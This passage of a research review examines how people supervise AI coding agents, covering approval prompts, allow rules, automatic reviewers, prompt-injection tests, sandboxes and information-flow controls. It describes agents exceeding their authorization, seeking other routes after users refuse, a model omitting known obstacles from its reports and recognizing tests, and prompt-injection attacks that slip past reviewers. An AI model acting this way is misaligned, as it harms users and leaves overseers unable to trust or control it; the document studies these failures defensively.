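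They also recommend giving users two ways to refuse, one that rejects a single action and one that rules out the whole approach. If users can reject only single actions, an assistant that is refused permission to upload a folder with one command might try another, and the user would have to recognize the same request in a different form. A hijacked assistant could keep asking until the user gave in.

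Vendors would need to test any of these designs by measuring what people do, because people's impressions are a poor guide. Yan's participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. A useful test would make attacks rare and count how often people refuse legitimate actions as well as harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues also propose showing people wrong or incomplete summaries to measure how often they notice.

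## Approval habits in usage records and developer surveys

Usage records show how often users approve an assistant's actions, but not how often they are right to, because nobody has marked which actions were harmful. In an experiment, researchers know which action is dangerous because they planted it. However, usage records cover many more people, and those people are doing their own work. Anthropic has published detailed records for Claude Code, and several research teams have asked developers about their habits.

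### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Fatigue could explain the increase, but so could better models that propose fewer bad commands, or a change in which commands trigger a prompt. Allow rules should have lowered the acceptance rate, because they let users turn off prompts for commands they always approve, and users should reject more of the prompts that remain.

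Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Interviews with 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) help explain why. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers treated planning as a negotiation. They might ask an agent why it had proposed two classes, or write the crucial piece of code themselves and give it to the agent. They did this because changing a design takes less work than changing finished code.

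Users who reject a plan are therefore often just asking for a better draft, so the 39% doesn't mean that users would refuse 39% of harmful plans.

### What an approval rate cannot show

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses only harmful requests has an approval rate of 99.99%, compared with 100% for someone who approves every request without reading it.

Real users also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because a command is clumsy or they have changed their minds. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, r the refusal rate for harmful requests and f the refusal rate for harmless ones. Then:

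approval rate = 1 − h × r − (1 − h) × f

If 0.01% of requests are harmful and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, users who miss every harmful request approve 97.00% of all requests, and users who catch every one approve 96.99%. A reported approval rate of 97% is therefore consistent with either group. Both groups refuse about 300 of every 10,000 requests, and at most one of those refusals prevents harm.

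Nobody has published the true share of harmful requests for Claude Code, but figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of how seldom an automatic reviewer objects. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven, or about 1% of the 720.

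Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests, about three times the rate of that reviewer. The two products require approval for different things, so this doesn't show that people are stricter, but it does show that a high approval rate proves little by itself. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often people approved Codex's requests, but they do report that the reviewer allowed 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. The remaining 0.9% could be mistakes by the staff or excessive caution by the reviewer.

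The case for fatigue has to rest on other evidence, and the best is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers were less likely to refuse a command known to be dangerous later in a session. The plan rejections also support it, because they show that users push back when they care about the question.

Other vendors describe the same problem without measuring it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says that as approvals accumulate, users stop inspecting them carefully, and that this gets worse when engineers switch between several agents. Cursor also says that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure measures only how often agents stop, so it doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

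### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

Many users have set their tools to show fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Most of the rules that Anthropic describes cover an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. A developer who often runs tests in Python has a reason to allow every command that begins with "python", but such a command can also delete a folder or upload it to a stranger. Anthropic considers these rules almost the same as allowing everything.

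Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of users who wrote a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, just under half did, which is still about 24% of active users. Such a rule would let a hijacked assistant run almost anything without asking.

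Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem among OpenAI's own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom allowed all commands beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards turned off.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines a drastic choice with one that may be very mild, since it includes people who only stopped the prompts for a single harmless command.

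The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative. Some of these sessions probably ran in isolated environments, and a few heavy users may account for many of them. But if harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, prompts could cover at most about 75% of them, even before counting the allow rules. If users refused 13.6% of the harmful actions they were prompted about, as Anthropic's testers did, prompts would stop about 10% of all harmful actions.

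An allow rule shows that the user thinks the prompts take more time than they are worth. It isn't itself a sign of fatigue, because someone can write one while fully alert. A more noticeable prompt may help people whose attention has faded, but it will only annoy someone who has decided that the prompts waste time.

Claude Code suspends broad allow rules while the automatic reviewer is on, so that the commands they cover go to the reviewer. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who returns to manual approval to be careful may therefore see far fewer prompts than they expect.

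### Approving automatically and interrupting

People can also supervise an assistant by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

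Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the assistant, but in a different way. That is plausible, although some of the pattern follows almost automatically from turning off approval prompts, since users can then correct the assistant only by interrupting it instead of waiting for the next prompt. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users mostly approve actions by hand because that was the default. People who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who left earlier.

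Whether interruptions stop dangerous actions is much less clear. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups of users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons listed, but the list is incomplete and some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

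A user also has to interrupt in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away to answer a message can easily miss a whole turn. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and probably few people watch for that long.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures may be lower. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Watching the agent helps least with these calls, because stopping it afterwards can't reverse them.

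Anthropic argues from these records that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence about approval prompts mostly supports this view. But the records don't show that people would stop a prompt injection by watching and interrupting instead.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm under manual approval and under automatic review. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking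 a company's entire source code scored 10.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automatic review. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The percentages depend on which sessions the safety system flags. For example, out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, the system might flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 (6.3%) contain serious harm, and 3,000 automatic sessions, many for trivial reasons, of which 72 (2.4%) do. Automatic review would then look much safer among the flagged sessions, although it led to slightly more harm overall. The bias could equally run the other way. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged.

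People also choose the mode to suit the task. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But people may leave automatic review running for longer, which gives the assistant more opportunities to do damage. Companies with sensitive code may also be less likely to share their data, which would leave them out of the comparison.

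People also do not check every action in a session under manual approval. Broad allow rules work in manual mode but not under automatic review, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the two modes as people set them up than about human attention. The grading is a further problem, because if the grading model and the automatic reviewer miss the same kinds of harm, the reviewer will let those actions through and the grader won't count them.

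Despite these problems, the comparison is useful because it covers real work, unlike Anthropic's experiment. It is decent evidence that automatic review is not obviously worse than manual approval in ordinary use, but weak evidence that automatic review more than halves serious harm. It also measures overreach from any cause, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection in particular.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

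Usage records can't show whether a user read a prompt before approving it, so researchers have asked developers directly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% often approved at least one type this way.

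Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The survey is too small to rule out a real difference between the groups.

Wu and colleagues point out that a code change stays on the screen and the developer can return to it, whereas an approval prompt interrupts other work and concerns an action that hasn't happened yet. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines, gave approval without close review less often for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Perhaps a diff gives people something concrete to check, as the more informative prompts did in Hossain and colleagues'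 experiment, or perhaps careful people are more likely to read diffs.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving actions without close review were still about 2.8 times as high for developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8).

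Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have shifted from approving each action to monitoring the agent, since 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. Approving freely may also lead people to encounter more incidents in their own work, as the question covered problems such as passwords in generated code. Either way, telling staff about past incidents looks like a poor way to get them to read approval prompts.

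Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less scrutiny than the others for six of the seven types of action. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, which means many would have no record to check for mistaken approvals.

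The survey has important limits. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, so two people who gave the same answer may see very different prompts. They also discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast, which may have removed some genuine answers from people who hurry.

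### How people decide what to allow

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle individual permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default, with some overlap between the answers. Yet 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so some people evidently feel attentive without reading requests carefully.

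A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because the answers are self-reported. Several of the 18 people they interviewed described how it happened. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said there is no point in using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

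The survey also asked which requests people would grant.

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | The agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | The request does not match the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
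| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights on the machine | 56.1% |

These rules of thumb are reasonable for catching an overeager assistant. One interviewee, for example, asks why when the assistant requests to delete something, and then prefers to delete it personally. The rules help less against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant can gather confidential data with read-only access and an attacker can choose actions that fit the task.

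People may not keep to their stated limits. Some of Yan's participants approved things they had ruled out beforehand. In Wu and colleagues' separate sample, about a fifth of participants often approved requests to read sensitive files without close review.

An assistant may keep working toward its goal after a user refuses its requests. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and tried another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Continuing is not always a fault, since Claude Code is meant to look for a safer approach after its reviewer blocks an action, but the user needs to be able to see what the assistant did instead.

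### Supervision before and after the prompt

Approving actions is only a small part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of supervision. Developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the task with it, occasionally watched it work and reviewed the result.

The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. But in the later surveys, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched and stepped in, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' said they interrupted or redirected agents. Habits may have changed in a year, and the interviewed developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that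 finished quickly. It is also easier to tick a survey box about watching than to describe doing it in an interview.

Developers intervene mostly to correct the agent's work. Wu and colleagues found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These reasons match those in Anthropic's records.

The interviewed developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and they had found ways to do it faster. They took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

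Such shortcuts may work well enough for ordinary bugs, which developers can fix later. They offer little protection against prompt injection, because the code can pass every test even if the assistant also sent a password file to a stranger, and a later review cannot undo the leak.

All 17 developers agreed that agents need limits from the start, but some did far more than others to set those limits. One kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had barely changed the settings. A third used an agent that a different team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model too.

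## Tests of automatic reviewers and other built-in protections

Vendors have built protections that work whether or not the user is paying attention. Testers can measure these more precisely than they can measure user behavior, because they can run the same attack on the same software hundreds of times. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer allows or blocks actions in the user's place, is one of the best documented. It is now the default mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

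### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and the assistant opens a web page for help. A detector first scans the page's text and attaches a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the model. The model then proposes its next action, and the software decides whether that action needs review.

Read-only actions on a fixed list run without review, as do actions that the user's narrower allow rules cover. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version control history. Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project folder go to the reviewer.

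The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, then produces a single token that means "block" or "allow". Anthropic instructs it to err toward blocking. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter blocks it, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

The reviewer has more than twenty rules for what to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logging and skipping the checks on a shared system. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and users can add their company's own servers. It must judge actions by their effects, so if the assistant writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script. It must also interpret consent narrowly. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission, and "clean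 up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

The reviewer never receives tool results, where planted text would appear. When Anthropic included them along with the assistant's explanations, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

After a block, the assistant receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Repeated blocks return control to the user or, if no user is present, end the session.

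Claude Code can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate assistant that treats its instructions as if a user had written them. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still compare it with what the user wanted. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its actions in case planted text hijacked it along the way, but this second check only adds a warning.

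### Misses and false alarms

In March 2026, Anthropic published the reviewer's scores on three sets of actions: harmless actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, real overeager actions in which the assistant had gone too far, and synthetic examples of data theft.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
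| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. As a result, the two stages together miss about 2.6 times as many overeager actions and about 3.2 times as many data thefts as the filter alone. Anthropic accepted this because the filter alone would wrongly block eight or nine of every 100 harmless actions, which few people would tolerate.

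The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It considers the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode and arguably a step backward for people who check every action carefully. Few people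 seem to check that carefully, since human testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where the reviewer later blocked 89%.

Apollo Research then spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the reviewer had initially missed 12% of the second set, its miss rate there would have fallen to just under 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic couldn't tune against.

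Anthropic also cites the payroll company Gusto as evidence that the reviewer is useful. About 10% of sessions there have included a block since mid-May. This is weak evidence, because false alarms alone could produce that rate. If the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Requests that don't say exactly what to change

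Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that could lead an assistant to exceed its permission. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests identify the exact target, while others only hint that something stale "could use attention". Each request has a set of permitted targets, and the test environment also contains similar ones that the assistant must leave alone, such as another person's job with almost the same name.

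The assistant made 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. The reviewer never received 93 of the 253 changes (36.8%), 51 of them unauthorized, because they were edits to files in the project folder. Among the changes it did review, it allowed 64 of 91 unauthorized ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate ones (31.9%).

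The edits matter because the test environment stored its lists of jobs and files inside the project folder. The assistant edited a list because it couldn't find the command for removing a stored file, not to evade the reviewer, but the edit had the same effect as the command. Many software projects have no such lists, but teams that manage servers through configuration files could face the same problem.

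The reviewer also seemed to react more to the size of an action than to whose property it affected. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized changes when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, though the pattern was weaker within each type of task. Deleting one branch looks routine, and the information about who owns it is usually in the tool results, which the reviewer doesn't receive. Withholding those results protects the reviewer from planted text, but here it also kept the reviewer from checking ownership.

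Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. More than two-thirds of the misses came from the stored-file tasks, and the miss rate without those tasks would have been 64%. The test also took place in April, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more context. Even so, the test is good evidence that the reviewer handles unclear permissions badly. The assistant safely completed 29.7% of requests in bypass mode and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four requests out of 128, which could easily be chance.

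Stating the limits of a task may help more. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark that ran 500 harmless tasks on four coding agents, in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. Claude Code's rate was 0% when the request included a sentence stating what the assistant was authorized to do, and 17.1% when it did not.

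A command the user clearly requested can still cause harm if it does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks Claude Code to deploy a project with a particular tool. Auto mode allows the command because it is exactly what the user asked for, but the tool also overwrites the project's source code. In a second case, a routine database update also deletes three tables. The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the reviewer to block the command. The assistant then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed.

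The trial run added about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed. It could help with Willison's example of a software package that secretly steals data, but a malicious package might check for a sandbox and steal data only when it runs outside one.

Auto mode offers much less protection against misuse, because it looks for consent in the user's own messages. *Ajar* (2026) tested the reviewer on proposed tool calls, and auto mode allowed every call when the instruction came from the user's message. Anthropic describes a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. But a user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The finding also suggests a risk for honest users who paste a stranger's text into their own message, since the reviewer may treat the stranger's instructions as the user's.

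### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection directly, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs tested each model ten times on each of 72 scenarios, which it did not share with Anthropic. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. The numbers of successful attacks below were calculated from the published percentages.

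| Model and setting | Attack success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with automatic review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. The drop from about two successful attacks to none is too small to show how much auto mode added. The Codex results are better evidence of a reviewer's value because GPT-5.6 Sol followed many more of the planted instructions. Automatic review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

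The true success rate can be above zero even if no attempt in a test succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on the true rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 720 attempts, that limit is about 0.4%.

But ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack, and a model that resists a planted email once will probably resist it the next nine times. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the test contains only 72 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the earlier limit and 4%, and probably closer to 4% for predicting how the models would handle a new attack. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios don't represent.

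### Objections to the test

A test that Anthropic paid for and chose to publish did not convince Willison (2026) that the company had solved the problem, though he wrote that he would love to believe it. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026 and hoped to be wrong. He wanted to work on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic disclosed several limitations relevant to this objection. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer a week before the article appeared, which could change the result for Codex. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the protections in the vendors' own browser extensions. This matters for the comparison because OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic made it harder for the company to prepare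 for them, but it still had influence over what to test.

The attacks were also fixed in advance. Trajectory Labs optimized them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them on newer ones. This made the comparison between the models fairly even, since none had faced these attacks before. But a real attacker can keep revising an attack against the model people are using.

Anthropic has tested its models against attackers who adapt. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the system card for Claude Fable 5 as showing that such attacks succeeded against the model 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance per attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would still have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so a persistent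 attacker would likely succeed in a smaller share of scenarios than that.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, built an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode from steps that each looked harmless, and that each of the attack's three versions succeeded in three or four of its five runs. According to Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode has a best-effort classifier and is "not a security guarantee". Five runs are too few to establish a precise rate, but even a few successes show that the zero result doesn't hold for every targeted attack.

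In an update to his post, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker. The attack therefore doesn't directly contradict the Trajectory Labs result, but the outcome is just as bad for the user. In a few runs, the model detected the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the model's attempt.

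In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested two Claude models against ordinary prompt injections in ten tasks that the researchers considered hard. The models used Anthropic's interface for controlling a computer, with its default safety classifiers on. Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks. Sonnet 5, one of the models with no failures in 720 attempts, fell for two. In both cases, the user wanted to send a sales report to a colleague, and the model sent it to an impersonator who had written from a similar address.

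This was a different product from Claude Code, and ten hand-picked tasks are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. But auto mode's design may also handle the type of attack seen in the two failures badly. If the user names the colleague without giving an address, a reviewer that receives only the user's messages and the tool calls can't easily identify the right address.

### How often models ask or stop on their own

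Training can also teach a model to ask before it acts. The clearest figure is still the 91% confirmation recall that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent in 2025. For newer models, OpenAI has emphasized a related measure of whether the model stays within its authorization when a task is difficult or impossible. In its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

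OpenAI designed this test after an incident involving its own models, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect score may partly result from OpenAI's attention to that one known failure. The improvement was smaller in a broader simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

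GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agent work. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which matters for supervision because many developers rely on an assistant's summary to learn what it did. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi argues that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

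Developers who build products with GPT-6.2 Astra also affect how often it asks for confirmation. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. In its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the model to keep working by making reasonable assumptions that the user can reverse, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This should lead the model to ask fewer, more important questions, though a hijacked model may still ignore the instruction.

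### Sandboxes

A sandbox still limits what a model can access after an attack has fooled it, so what a successful attacker can reach is a more informative measure of a sandbox than the attack success rate.

Sandboxes also reduce the number of approval prompts, because the assistant can act freely inside the boundary. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. If fatigue depends mainly on the number of prompts, this should help people pay attention to the remaining ones. However, even fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment seldom refused dangerous commands.

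*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with an enforced gate for four coding agents. With the gate in place, agents requested something off limits in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate refused every time. One agent tried seven times in a single step, which might have worn down a human reviewer but had no effect on the gate. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Such events were too rare for a firm comparison, and the study's own analysis was inconclusive. No agent followed the instructions the researcher had planted in code comments and other files.

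Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because users must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox also does not prevent harm inside its boundary. In AmPermBench, the assistant did much of its damage by editing files in the project folder, where almost any sandbox would let it write.

Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials out of their reach. Willison agrees that this is the only safe way to run an agent that an attacker might target. The advice is harder to follow for an email assistant, because the inbox contains the sensitive data and attackers can send messages to it.

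### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control tries to solve this problem by restricting what an assistant can do after it reads untrusted text. Software labels every piece of data to record whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the assistant combines several pieces, the result takes the most cautious label of each kind. A summary of a trusted calendar and a stranger's email is untrusted, and a summary that includes a secret file is secret.

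*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Microsoft, uses two rules. The assistant may take a consequential action by itself only if untrusted text played no part in the decision. It may send data out if every recipient has permission to read that data. Anything else needs the user's approval. In the holiday example, the planted email would have made the decision to send a resignation letter untrusted, so the software would have asked the user before sending it.

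Applied simply, these rules would leave the assistant almost unable to act after it opened its first email. The researchers build on a design with two models. The planning model receives untrusted text as a sealed variable, which it can pass to a tool without reading. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the text and answers questions about it. If the planning model does read the text, everything it decides afterward counts as untrusted.

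Their own agent, Prudentia, goes further by telling the planning model about the rules, so that the model can avoid opening envelopes unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action.

Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring the benefit by autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can safely take without human approval. They track it with two measures, the number of approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks and the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

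| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Labels, rules and sealed variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The share of tasks the agent could finish alone more than doubled. On a second benchmark, where agents commented or voted on web pages, planted text diverted unprotected models in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. It never diverted Prudentia, and Prudentia needed no approvals there. These tasks suited the design especially well because the agent could complete them without reading what strangers wrote.

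For actions that run without approval, the rules provide the protection rather than a model's judgment, which gives stronger assurance than a low score on a fixed set of attacks. The protection still depends on correct labels, and it doesn't address misuse or the model's own mistakes. For example, an assistant could misunderstand a trusted request and delete the wrong folder.

The weakest assumption Kolluri and colleagues make is that the user would stop every harmful action they are still asked to approve, which is far from what Anthropic's testers did. A mistake can do more harm when the user vouches for a whole document. If a tired user vouches for a planted email, the assistant treats all of its contents as trusted and can act on them without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts should show where the data came from, but leave the design of such prompts for later work.

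### Acting on a screen

Labels are harder to apply when an assistant works by looking at a screen and clicking, because a single screenshot may contain a trustworthy menu, a stranger's comment and a button that an attacker controls. Seip and colleagues cover the whole screen and uncover only the parts they can show to be trustworthy. They do this with the accessibility tree, the structured description of a screen that software for blind users reads aloud.

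The planning model receives only the uncovered parts. A second model receives everything but can return only a specific kind of value, such as a date or an email address. Before the planning model can use that value in a consequential action, software checks it against an independent source. For the sales report, the source would be the user's contact list, and the impersonator's address would fail the check. An attacker can therefore make a task fail but can't substitute their own value.

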